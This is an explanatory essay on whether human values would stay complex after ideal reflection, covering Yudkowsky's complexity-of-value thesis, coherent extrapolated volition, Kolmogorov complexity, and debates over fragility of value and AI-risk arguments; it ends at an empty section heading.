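# Would Human Values Still Be Complex After Ideal Reflection?

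## The thesis and the question it left open

The complexity of value thesis is that no short set of rules captures what humans care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI), developed it in the late 2000s while working out what goals people should give to a machine far more capable than themselves. People usually support the thesis by pointing to what humans want now, but many arguments that use it concern what humans would want after learning more and thinking longer. What a person wants now can differ sharply from what they would want then, and the two need not be equally complex.

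### What a person wants now and on reflection

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him. He is missing only one fact, and he would change his request as soon as he learned it.

In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a person who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would look back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred wants in the sense that matters. He adds that this is a longer step than the one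 about the diamond, because Fred would need a good deal of argument before he accepted it.

Fred's wish to kill Steve is one of his *present preferences*, which are what he wants now, as shown by his choices, feelings and stated views. His *reflective values* are what he would value after ideal reflection. Other writers call these "extrapolated" or "idealized" values. *Idealization* is the procedure that leads from present preferences to reflective values. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes three main directions it can take: learning more facts, considering more arguments, and gaining self-knowledge along with some self-control. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, and believes the motive is kindness, might drop the campaign after seeing how much of it was bitterness toward the people who wear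 them.

Arbital's definition doesn't count changes of mind produced by arguments that work by "hacking my brain", as a hypnotic pattern might. Idealization therefore needs a standard for telling a good reason to change one's mind from something that merely causes the change. On this account, that standard also has to come from the person.

Philosophers proposed theories of this kind well before anyone applied them to AI. Richard Brandt tied rational desire to what survives full exposure to facts and logic. Peter Railton tied a person's good to what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. David Lewis tied value to what people would be disposed to value if they could imagine it fully.

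Idealization also needs a stopping point, and the usual candidate is *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which a person's principles and particular judgments support each other and there is no reason for further revision. John Rawls proposed the method for reaching it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* says that people begin with considered judgments, those made in circumstances fit for moral thought, and then look for general principles that might accommodate them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they must revise one of them.

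Suppose a woman believes that the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness. She also feels bound by a promise to a friend who has since died, even though breaking it would make several living people slightly happier. She can restore consistency by weakening her principle or by dismissing the feeling as a habit she need not honor. If she sides with her judgments in case after case, she will end with a long list of values, but if she sides with the principle each time, she will end with a short one. Both are equilibria, and the definition gives her no basis for preferring either.

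### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay applied idealization to AI. It proposed that an AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), which is what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The extrapolation should also include how people influence each other as they mature, rather than model each person as if they had done all their thinking alone.

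"Coherent" means that the AI acts only on wishes that people's extrapolated selves share. Yudkowsky would weigh how strong and settled a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might offset a weak, confused wish of 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen.

Three quantities describe how an extrapolation can go badly. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when a person might come to want any of several things. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if given one and complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. At the greatest distances, the person would find their own extrapolated wish incomprehensible, and Yudkowsky would be much more willing to let such wishes block an action than require one. If spread and muddle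 grow too large, the AI should leave the problem open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

CEV is a form of *indirect specification*. It gives an AI a way to find out what humans value instead of a list of those values. The definition leaves open whether such a list would be long or short.

### How the thesis arose

The case for a long list came three years later, in posts that Yudkowsky wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes someone in a wheelchair watching a building burn with their mother inside. They have an Outcome Pump, a hypothetical device that makes any outcome its user specifies more likely but doesn't understand what the user meant. They ask it to increase their mother's distance from the center of the building, and the gas main explodes, flinging her body into the air. If they rule out explosions, she falls from a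 second-story window and breaks her neck. Besides her survival, they want her to be free of burns and trauma and still in touch with the people she knows. They would accept the death of the family dog to save her life, but would rather avoid it.

Each patch to the wish reveals something else the user cared about but had not thought to mention. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains "an entire human morality", and that this morality has a large but finite Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. In a May 2024 note, he objected to reading the post as a claim that machines would struggle to understand human values. He wrote that the post is about how much an AI would have to *want*, rather than how much it could predict.

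The thesis is about *terminal values*, which are things people want for their own sake and not as a means to something else. A long list of wants is not enough to support it, because many wants are only means, or *instrumental values*. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) contrasts wanting to give one's sister penicillin with wanting to save her life. English uses "want" for both, but if penicillin turned out to be poison, the first want would disappear and the second would remain. In a complicated world, one terminal value can generate any number of instrumental ones. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* gives the example of the desire to survive, which lies behind countless everyday actions. The two kinds of value are hard to tell apart. Yudkowsky thinks that people do not know what their own values are and can find out only through error-prone investigation.

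Yudkowsky's November 2007 post *Thou Art Godshatter* supported the thesis with an evolutionary argument that natural selection left humans with many separate drives and no single overriding goal. His January 2009 post *Value is Fragile* added the claim that leaving out even one part of human value could ruin the future. It also widened the subject slightly by referring to "human morals and metamorals", where metamorals are presumably the standards people use when they revise their morals.

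Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) then presented the position at an academic conference on artificial general intelligence. ("Friendly AI" was his name for a superhuman AI with good effects.) The paper recommends having the AI learn human values in detail and use them "as a basis for further normalization and reflection". On that wording, the target is whatever reflection makes of present values.

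As evidence that people have many terminal values, writers on the thesis usually cite the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake. Its eighteen entries, some of which group several values together, include life and consciousness, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship and love, a just distribution of goods, freedom, adventure and novelty, and a good reputation.

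Some of these might be valued only as means to others. *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky's later and fuller statement of the thesis, offers a test. An agent that cared only about happiness might promote freedom if it had little power, because freedom often makes people happier. With unlimited power, it would have better options, such as creating a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would no longer have a reason to promote freedom. Anyone who thinks that world would be missing something valuable without freedom values freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

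It is a good test of what people want now, but a weaker test of what they would want in the end, because it relies on a present reaction to an imagined world, and reflection might revise that reaction. Yudkowsky concedes something close to this when he writes that the thesis cannot be established for certain without a worked-out metaethics, a theory of what moral claims are about. His example of one is reflective equilibrium. The LessWrong Wiki article similarly allows that one can coherently suppose only some human values are morally relevant, and that those form a "tractable subset".

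### The question Wei Dai asked

In 2011 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, used that concession to challenge the thesis. Dai took up a suggestion from a recent series of posts by the blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, that a person's actual values may be the ones they would endorse in reflective equilibrium rather than the ones they appear to have today. If so, the evolutionary story explains why humans have so many drives but does not show that their values are complex. Much of what looks like value might be mere behavior that people would discard after enough reflection.

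Some of the complexity in human minds is plainly like that. A person with Tourette syndrome may curse at random, and some people get hooked on gambling unusually easily. Describing either tendency precisely would take a lot of information, yet hardly anyone would list it among the person's values. Dai said that defenders of the thesis need a further argument that much of the remaining complexity is different. He asked what reasons there were for thinking human values complex, without claiming that they are simple. He also asked whether people with a strong intuition that values should be simple, who would throw out anything on the border between behavior and value, might be right about their own values.

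So people have used one name for two theses. The *weak thesis* is that present preferences are complex. The *strong thesis* is that reflective values are complex. Both concern the values themselves, not the length of an instruction such as "find out what people would want". Frankena's list and the burning building are good evidence for the weak thesis, which Dai accepted. The strong thesis also requires that idealization preserve most of the complexity or replace it with new complexity. Reflection could add complexity, since people who learn more may find more to care about. Yudkowsky's writing draws on both theses. The evolutionary argument is about drives that people already have, while CEV and the 2011 paper are about what those drives would become after reflection.

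The strong thesis is easy to confuse with two related questions. The first, which Dai raised in an earlier post, *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, is whether only a few human values scale, meaning that people keep wanting more as resources grow. If so, a superintelligence with just those few values might deliver almost everything people want, even if the full list were long and reflection left it unchanged. The second is whether people would agree. Forethought's more recent essay, *Convergence and Compromise*, considers whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, converge on an accurate understanding of what makes the future good. But people could converge on a long list of values, or each settle on a different short one.

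Replies to Dai's question fall into three groups. On one view, reflection tidies people's values but leaves many separate ones. On another, reflection shows that most of them are means, habits or special cases, and a short description replaces them. On the third, there is no single result, because what survives depends on who reflects and how.

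## How to measure whether values are simple

Complexity in the thesis means Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. This definition makes parts of the dispute about reflective values precise.

### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object and then stops. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string with the short description "32 repetitions of '01'". A string of 64 coin flips almost certainly has no such description, so a program for it would have to contain nearly the whole string.

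An object can look complicated and still be simple in this sense. The digits of pi show no obvious pattern, but a short program can generate as many of them as anyone wants.

To measure values this way, we have to write them as something a program could output, such as a rule V that takes a full description of a possible world and returns a number for how good that world is. K(V) is then the length of the shortest program for V. English phrases are a poor guide to this length. "Maximize happiness" has only 18 characters because the reader already knows what happiness is. Mathematicians account for background knowledge with *conditional complexity*, K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. The program for what a phrase describes can be short when a human brain is given as input, but long otherwise. How many bits a definition of pleasure would take is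 a separate question.

Program length also depends on the programming language. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, compares Lisp with Python. Anyone can run a Lisp program in Python by putting a Lisp interpreter in front of it, which adds only the interpreter's length. The interpreter is the same for every object, so the Lisp and Python measures never differ by more than a fixed constant, a result called the invariance theorem.

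Bédard treats the constant as irrelevant for long enough strings, but it can matter a great deal for short ones, as *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe cheating by designing a language in which the program for some chosen object is the single character 0. The same trick could make a favorite moral theory one character long by hiding it in the language. They add that nobody has settled what makes a language "reasonable". Kolmogorov expected estimates from reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008).

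If Kolmogorov was right, an estimate that human values take up 80 bits would mean little, because a change of language could change the figure by more than that. An estimate of 8,000 bits would be rough but usable, and an estimate in megabytes would hardly change. The measure can therefore distinguish values that would fill a page of code from values that would fill a library, but it is much less useful for telling which of two short principles is simpler.

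Another limit, which Hutter notes, is that one can approximate K from above but not compute it. A search can keep finding shorter programs for an object, but no general method can certify that the latest one is the shortest. Bédard proves by contradiction that K can't be computed. If some program could compute K, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order until it found one with a complexity above a billion bits, and print it. But that program would itself be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string's complexity couldn't be above a billion bits.

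Someone who thinks reflective values are simple could win the dispute by producing a short description of them, while someone who thinks they are complex can mostly just point to failed attempts to write one. Yudkowsky cites Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure and Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce it to better compression of sensory data. He grants that there is "no central demonstration that all these proposals must fail".

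### What the counting argument shows

Yudkowsky expects such proposals to fail because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. There are 2^n strings of n bits. A program that shortens one of them by at least k bits has at most n − k bits, and there are only 2^(n−k+1) − 1 programs that short. Each program outputs at most one string, so the fraction of strings that can be shortened by at least k bits is less than 2^(1−k). For example, less than a quarter can be shortened by three bits or more.

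Yudkowsky applies this to strings of 1,000 bytes and writes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 of them can shrink to 990 bytes. That is true but much too weak. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so the bound is 2^−79, or about 1 in 600 billion trillion. His figure is about right for a saving of ten *bits*, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives exactly that bound when each program has to mark its own end.

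The corrected number makes the argument look stronger, but the bound is for strings drawn at random, with every string equally likely, and human values didn't arise that way. Almost all 1,000-byte strings are gibberish, but the ones people use, such as letters, photographs and tables of planetary positions, usually compress well because an orderly process produced them.

Yudkowsky contrasts values with reasoning, which he thinks has a simple core, roughly a preference for simpler hypotheses and a rule for updating on evidence. Humans picked up enough of that core to work out how planets move, although natural selection had only tested them on questions such as where to find fruit. Yet a case-by-case list of good and bad inferences would run far past 1,000 bytes, and counting would give the same tiny odds that it had a short core. If those odds do not rule out a simple core for reasoning,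 they cannot rule one out for values either.

A defender of complexity therefore needs evidence about where human values come from, such as the argument that messy brains make simple values improbable, or evidence that the parts of a description are independent. Yudkowsky illustrates independence with someone explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe packed with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After one correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and after another, a human living in a simulation. Each correction supplies something the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones. If the corrections went on for long enough, the description would be long and would not compress. However, this evidence relies on present reactions, as did the test that compared freedom with happiness.

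### What reflection can do to the length

Let H stand for everything about humans and their culture that reflection starts from, and F for the idealization procedure. Applying F to H gives the reflective values V. One way to write a program for V is to take the shortest program for H and the shortest program for F, and add a few instructions that feed the output of one into the other. The shortest program for V cannot be longer than this one, so

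K(V) ≤ K(F) + K(H) + c,

where c is the fixed cost of the joining instructions. Hutter lists the general rule among the basic properties of K, under the name "information non-increase".

The inequality requires that a computer could in principle carry out F and that F finishes. If reflection would go on forever, the program also has to specify when to read off the result, but this adds little to its length. By Hutter's bound for whole numbers, picking out any one of the first million steps takes fewer than 30 bits, plus a constant.

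The sum may also count some information twice. If each person has to supply their own standard for what counts as a good reason to change their mind, much of F is already in H. One can then replace K(F) with K(F|H), the length of the shortest description of the procedure given a full description of the people.

The inequality sets an upper limit on the complexity of V but no lower limit. Suppose H contains ten thousand separate moral reactions. V may fit on a single line if F keeps only the reactions that follow from one principle the person accepts, or it may be almost as long as H if F keeps every reaction the person still has after learning the facts. Reflection could lead the woman who made a promise to her late friend to either result. So even with this inequality, proving the weak thesis would not prove the strong one.

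Reflection can also make values longer to describe, but the extra information has to come from somewhere. It might come from the procedure, if F includes elaborate standards for what counts as a good argument. It might come from chance. If a person would reach different values depending on which of two arguments they heard first, a program for V has to record which one it was. It might also come from new experience, as when someone meets an unfamiliar art form and comes to value it for its own sake. A person who only reasons from fixed premises by fixed rules cannot end up with values that contain much more information than the premises and rules did, however long they think.

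That last result holds for an observer with unlimited computing power, but Finzi and colleagues argue that it is misleading for observers with limited computing power. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI system, reached superhuman strength using only the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, with no human data. The rules and the algorithm are simple to describe, but the trained network is large. By Kolmogorov's measure, the network contains little information beyond the rules and the algorithm, since a short program could repeat the training. Finzi and colleagues think this measure leaves out what the network has learned.

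In one experiment, neural networks were trained to predict the patterns that a simple rule produces in a row of cells after many steps. Networks with little computing power could not apply the rule step by step, and seem to have instead learned a growing stock of shortcuts about recurring shapes and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, a network that worked through the steps did better, and the learned description suddenly became much shorter.

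Reflective values might be like those patterns. A short program could perhaps generate them by simulating ages of human thought, while anyone who had to act on them now would need a long list of rules. Yudkowsky considers an extreme version, a tiny program that reruns whole evolutionary histories and discards a hundred billion intelligent species until it finds one similar to humanity. He does not count it as a simple specification of value, because it would use an unrealistic amount of computing power and because creating and discarding so many minds would be an atrocity. Leonid Levin's version of the measure, the standard way to penalize slow programs, would not exclude this one, because it adds only the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A run of 10^30 steps adds about 100 bits.

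### The inherited part and the learned part

The genome gives a rough upper limit on the part of H that humans inherit. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (2022) reported a gapless sequence of 3.055 billion base pairs, which left out only the Y chromosome. *The complete sequence of a human Y chromosome* (2023) added another 62 million, for a total of about 3.1 billion. Each position holds one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome comes to about 775 megabytes.

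*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates that specifying the connections in a human brain takes up to 10^15 bits, more than 100,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome cannot list the connections, so it encodes rules for growing them. Any drives and moral feelings that humans inherit have to fit into the genome's 775 megabytes.

The ceiling is higher than necessary because the genome contains long repeats that could be compressed and, as *On the Existence of Information Bottlenecks in Living and Non-Living Systems* (2023) notes, also has to build the rest of the body. But it is too low in one respect, because a genome does nothing without a cell to read it, and a program written from scratch would have to include the relevant chemistry.

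Culture adds to what the genome specifies. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) describes the genome as specifying a developmental process that builds a brain able to learn from experience. What that brain learns, including a person's language, religion and promises to friends, is not in the genome. Random variation during development also affects the brain in ways that nobody could predict from the genome alone, as *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) points out. Culture, which has accumulated historical accidents over thousands of years, has no equally convenient upper bound.

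These figures rule out very little. Yudkowsky's informal standard for complexity is that Frankena's list would not fit on one page of Python code. A page of code is perhaps 2,500 characters, and the genome could hold about 300,000 such pages. Reflective values could take up one page or a hundred thousand and still be well below the genome's capacity.

### Pointers, outcomes and partial success

K(V) is the length of the values themselves. Discussions of AI often turn on some other quantity that is easy to mistake for it.

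One measure is the length of a *pointer* to the values, which is what indirect specification gives an AI. The AI can study humans directly, so its designers only have to supply the procedure and don't have to write out H. The relevant length is then K(F|H). The pointer could fit on one page even if the values took up gigabytes, just as a library's call number is shorter than the book it locates. A short statement of CEV is therefore no evidence that human values are simple.

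The pointer may not be short either. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an AI could infer about a person's wants if it knew exactly how the person would behave in every situation. The AI would have to separate what the person wants from how they turn wants into actions, including their mistakes. Several absurd separations fit the behavior perfectly. The person might want exactly what they do at each moment, want nothing at all, or want the reverse of everything they do and fail every time. Each of these is about as simple as any explanation of the behavior can be, so an AI that looks for the simplest explanation will not find the person's wants. Someone has to add assumptions about which behavior counts as a mistake, and those assumptions make the pointer longer.

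They also argue that any sensible account of a person adds a great deal of information, even for someone who already knows how the person behaves. But much of the information they cite is about error, such as how much an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate compared with wine. This describes how people fall short of what they want, and someone could fall short of a very simple aim in very complicated ways.

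The complexity of *outcomes* is another separate measure. Dai's earlier post about values that scale describes an alien that has all the values of a typical human, plus an even stronger wish to fill the universe with matter arranged for maximum pleasure. As long as it can't fulfill that wish, the alien behaves much like anyone else. If it handed its values to a superintelligent AI, the universe would become uniform, even though those values are at least as complex as a human's.

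Simple aims can also have elaborate-looking results. The wish to win at Go has led people to write very sophisticated Go programs. But in Kolmogorov's sense, the best outcome for a simple aim is not much more complex than the situation the aim applies to. A program could find that outcome by scoring every possible one, and it would need only the aim, a description of what is possible and some fixed instructions. If many outcomes tie for best, the one that comes about may contain more information, but that information does not come from the aim. A rich and varied future would therefore not prove that the values behind it were complex.

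A final measure is the number of bits needed to secure *most* of the value, say 90% of it. Suppose that after reflection people kept all eighteen entries on Frankena's list. If the entries counted equally and their values added up, an AI that ignored one would lose about 6% of the total. If a single entry accounted for 90% of the total, describing that entry would be enough. If the values multiplied together, an AI that left any entry at zero would lose everything. K(V) would be nearly the same in all three cases. Yudkowsky expects something close to multiplication. He suggests that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve 0% of the value rather than 95%, for instance if the missing bytes specified that somebody must be conscious to enjoy it.

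### When the thesis counts as true

In Yudkowsky's Arbital entry, the thesis is true if, with workable and acceptable methods of building AI, there is no reliably knowable way to specify the AI's "object-level preferences" (its goals about the world itself) with low complexity and still achieve enough of the possible value. "Enough" might mean 90% or even 20%, so the condition uses the number of bits needed for partial success, not K(V).

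The thesis also excludes pointers, which Yudkowsky calls "meta" solutions. His examples are an AI that asks about ambiguities while it learns from labeled examples, an AI that models what people mean by their instructions, and CEV. All of them get the information they lack from humans, so their code could be short however long the values were. The thesis concerns an AI that must already contain all the information it needs when its designers finish it. If pointers counted, one short pointer would refute the thesis even if human values were very complex. Yudkowsky could then no longer use the thesis to explain why designers cannot write the goals in by hand and need an AI that learns them.

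The Arbital condition and the strong thesis can each be true without the other. Suppose reflective values need a very long description, but one item that people can already identify and easily specify provides 90% of what matters. The strong thesis is then true, but the condition fails. Now suppose reflection would lead everyone to the same short principle, but nobody today can tell which one. The condition holds in this case because nobody could reliably know what to write, even though the strong thesis is false.

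A commenter on Yudkowsky's entry went further, arguing that even if every human were certain of wanting only as much diamond as possible, people would still not be ready to commit irrevocably to one concrete specification of that goal. If the commenter is right, the condition is almost sure to hold, for reasons that have little to do with the length of V.

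## Why the argument for AI risk depends on values after reflection

The complexity thesis matters outside philosophy mainly because it supports an argument that advanced AI could ruin the future. In outline, the argument has three premises:

1. A sufficiently powerful AI will reshape the world to fit its goals.
2. Those goals will lack most of what humans value unless somebody puts it there.
3. A future that lacks most of what humans value is nearly worthless.

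If all three are true and nobody manages to put human values into the AI, the future will be nearly worthless. Yudkowsky makes most of this argument in *Value is Fragile*, where he writes that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals and metamorals reliably and in detail.

Critics have disputed every premise. Katja Grace, founder of the research project AI Impacts, doubts the first in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She thinks an AI could work to make Walmart profitable much as an employee would, by planning and forecasting, without any drive to turn the whole world to that purpose.

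A common objection to the second premise is that any intelligent mind would come to share the most basic human values, such as a dislike of endless repetition. Yudkowsky replies that humans want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve. Most other minds, he argues, would explore only as much as was useful to them, and then repeat the best option they had found. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an AI wouldn't come to share human values by correcting its own flaws either. It would fix whatever it already counted as a flaw, and a lack of concern for humans probably wouldn't count.

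### Worthless by whose standard?

The third premise is where reflection comes in, because a future can only be worthless by some standard.

By the standard of present preferences, a universe in which one perfect experience repeats forever would be a bad outcome, since most people today would be appalled by it. A critic can say that this reaction is left over from evolution, and that people would drop it after thinking it through. If so, a future without novelty would lack nothing that people would still want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions such critics in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024): friends who think that endlessly repeating the best experience would be fine, and others who see nothing wrong with living in a machine that supplies pleasant illusions. The LessWrong Wiki nevertheless uses the present standard when it describes how an AI with slightly wrong values might produce results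 that most of us "would now consider as unacceptable".

Yudkowsky must be judging the future by reflective values rather than present preferences. In *Value is Fragile*, he welcomes a future full of beings whose pleasures and projects he could never understand. He also thinks people are right to abandon old rules when a higher rule justifies the change, and that these higher rules exist only in human brains. On this account, a good future is one that people would endorse after revising their values by their own standards.

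If the standard is the values people would hold after reflection, how much the third premise assumes depends on how far the AI's goals are from those values. A universe of paperclips would be worthless by almost any values people might reach. Someone who ended up a hedonist, believing that only pleasure is good, would object to it as much as someone who valued everything on Frankena's list.

The case is different for near misses, such as an AI that fills the galaxies with conscious beings who enjoy the same hour over and over. This future may be close to ideal if reflection leads to hedonism, or close to worthless if novelty, truth and friendship survive reflection as separate values. Anyone who condemns it before knowing where reflection leads is assuming that such values would survive, which is most of what the strong thesis claims.

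Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can establish the complexity thesis without a metaethics, and the same is true of this part of the risk argument. Reflective equilibrium, the metaethics he gives as an example, wouldn't settle whether the thesis is true, because it can end in a long list of values or a short one.

### Why a near miss might be ruinous

The strong thesis alone doesn't imply that near misses are worthless, since losing one value out of many might do very little harm. *Fragility of value* is the further claim that a small error in specifying values can lose most of what is valuable. The LessWrong Wiki compares this to getting nine digits of a ten-digit phone number right, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to their friend. A ten-digit number takes only about 33 bits to specify, so something can be fragile without being complex.

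Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but doesn't mind repetition, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants to feel that it has made discoveries, found love and helped friends, but doesn't care whether it really has. A third makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he isn't sure this is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value.

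Grace objects that these are odd examples of a small error, because each sets a whole component of value to zero. By the same reasoning, human faces would be fragile, since a face without a nose no longer looks typical, yet programs that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. She shows eight computer-generated faces that she did not pick for quality. All of them have noses, and the worst failure she remembers was a face made of neon green goo.

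Grace says that an adult writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. She guesses that writing values down this way was closer to the plan in 2009. An AI that learned values from a great deal of data would be more likely to get many things slightly wrong. It might have a slightly different concept of justice, or care a little too much about satisfaction compared with joy. She doesn't see why that would be a disaster, especially since one person might arrive at somewhat different values depending on how their reflection happened to go.

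She is right that the examples show very little about small errors spread across many values. But the comparison with faces is weak because a face generator produces typical faces like the ones it learned from. A program that searched for the most beautiful face possible would look far beyond those, and with a slightly wrong standard of beauty it might select something that no human would call a face.

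How much a small error in an AI's goal matters therefore depends on how the AI pursues that goal. *Review of 'But exactly how complex and fragile?'*, a response to an earlier post by Grace, treats fragility as how much the outcome changes when the goal changes in a given way and everything else stays the same. The same flawed goal could be ruinous in an AI that maximizes it but fairly harmless in one that optimizes more mildly. The researcher John Wentworth adds that calling an error "small" requires a way to measure the distance between goals. Two goals that seem nearly identical to people could be far apart in the concepts an AI uses.

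Carlsmith sets out the argument that extreme optimization makes small errors large. Its usual name is "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people start aiming at it. Let U be how good an outcome is by people's reflective values, and let U′ be the AI's slightly wrong version. Among familiar outcomes, U and U′ go up and down together, so the error may not show. A very powerful AI can choose from far more outcomes, most of them unlike anything in human experience, and there the correlation may vanish. If it does, knowing that an outcome scores as high as possible on U′ reveals nothing about its score on U. The best estimate of U is then its average over all the outcomes the AI could choose:

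E[U | U′ is at its maximum] = E[U].

Most ways of arranging the matter in the universe contain nothing that anyone wants, so this average is close to zero.

Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and end in opposite suburbs. Most of the theories agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, because people designed them to fit such cases. They disagree at the extremes, where utilitarianism might recommend covering the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality might recommend spending all our time singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

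The argument applies whether human values reduce to a short principle or form a long list. Someone who wants to maximize happiness minus suffering and someone who wants only to minimize suffering would agree about most hospitals and charities. With unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss, while the second would empty it of anything that can suffer. Giving an AI slightly wrong values could therefore be ruinous even if the strong thesis were false.

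But Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive. It still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down. As it stands, the argument also implies that humans with slightly different values would ruin the future for one another.

Wentworth suggests how an explanation might begin. Near the best possible world, w*, one can approximate the value of another world, w, by

U(w) ≈ U(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*),

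where the matrix H records how fast value falls in each direction of change. Some directions might hardly matter, such as the color of the houses, while others might matter enormously, such as whether anyone is conscious. If the AI's error can shift the world only in the unimportant directions, people lose little. If it can shift the world in an important one, they may lose a lot. Wentworth warns that the model has a long list of problems. One limitation is that the approximation works only near w*, and extreme optimization of the wrong goal may end up nowhere near it. Still, it makes clear that "Is value fragile?" has no answer until someone specifies the errors and the limits on what the AI can do.

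### Fussy and easygoing views

Another way to assess the third premise is to ask how many possible futures would be good by a given moral view. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill do this by assigning 0 to extinction and 1 to a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two, and a future worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great".

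They then consider futures in which humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome. A view is *fussy* if mostly-great futures are very unlikely under those conditions (below 1%, for example). The more likely such futures are, the more *easygoing* the view is.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people living around one star. The people are free, peaceful and very happy, and there is hardly any animal suffering. This sounds mostly great, but they think most plausible moral views either imply that it is much less good than it sounds or are about as hard to satisfy for some other reason.

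They argue in part that a single flaw can remove most of a future's value, even if everything else goes well. They model the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. People living with such a flaw might not notice it. They might treat digital minds as property even though those minds matter morally, or build vast numbers of blissful machines even though friendship and achievement also matter.

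Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider the forms a moral view can take. On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources people put to good use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Filling all the reachable galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because the best uses of resources are probably much better than nearly all the others.

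A view that puts a ceiling on value can still be linear in practice, which makes it harder to satisfy than it seems. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, which may contain a huge number of other civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range the value curve is almost straight.

If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, the result depends on how good and bad things combine. If people total the two separately, treat them symmetrically, and count one common-sense utopia as halfway to the ceiling on good, then one star system's worth of misery is halfway to the ceiling on bad. A civilization spread over 10^22 stars would then fall short of mostly great if it devoted even one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad things.

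The view becomes easygoing if good and bad things cancel out before the ceiling applies, but this has a strange consequence. If a future contained a million galaxies of misery and just enough happy galaxies to make it as good as extinction, adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that even much more reflection would be unlikely to make people's views easygoing. If they are right, that is evidence about reflective values, but this inference is less secure than the rest of their argument, because a survey of possible views doesn't show which ones people would settle on. Someone very sure that the common-sense utopia is close to ideal might accept the strange consequence and keep the easygoing view.

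A fussy view can also be simple. Total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by their total well-being, is a natural candidate for a short description of value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill use it as their standard example of a linear view. Someone whose values had been reduced to that one principle could be much harder to satisfy than someone who valued many different things.

Achieving a tiny fraction of the best possible value is also different from achieving almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that many futures that fall well short of being mostly great would still be wonderful in absolute terms. They give good reasons to expect humanity to miss most of the value it could have had, but that is a weaker claim than the third premise.

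### Risk arguments that do not need the strong thesis

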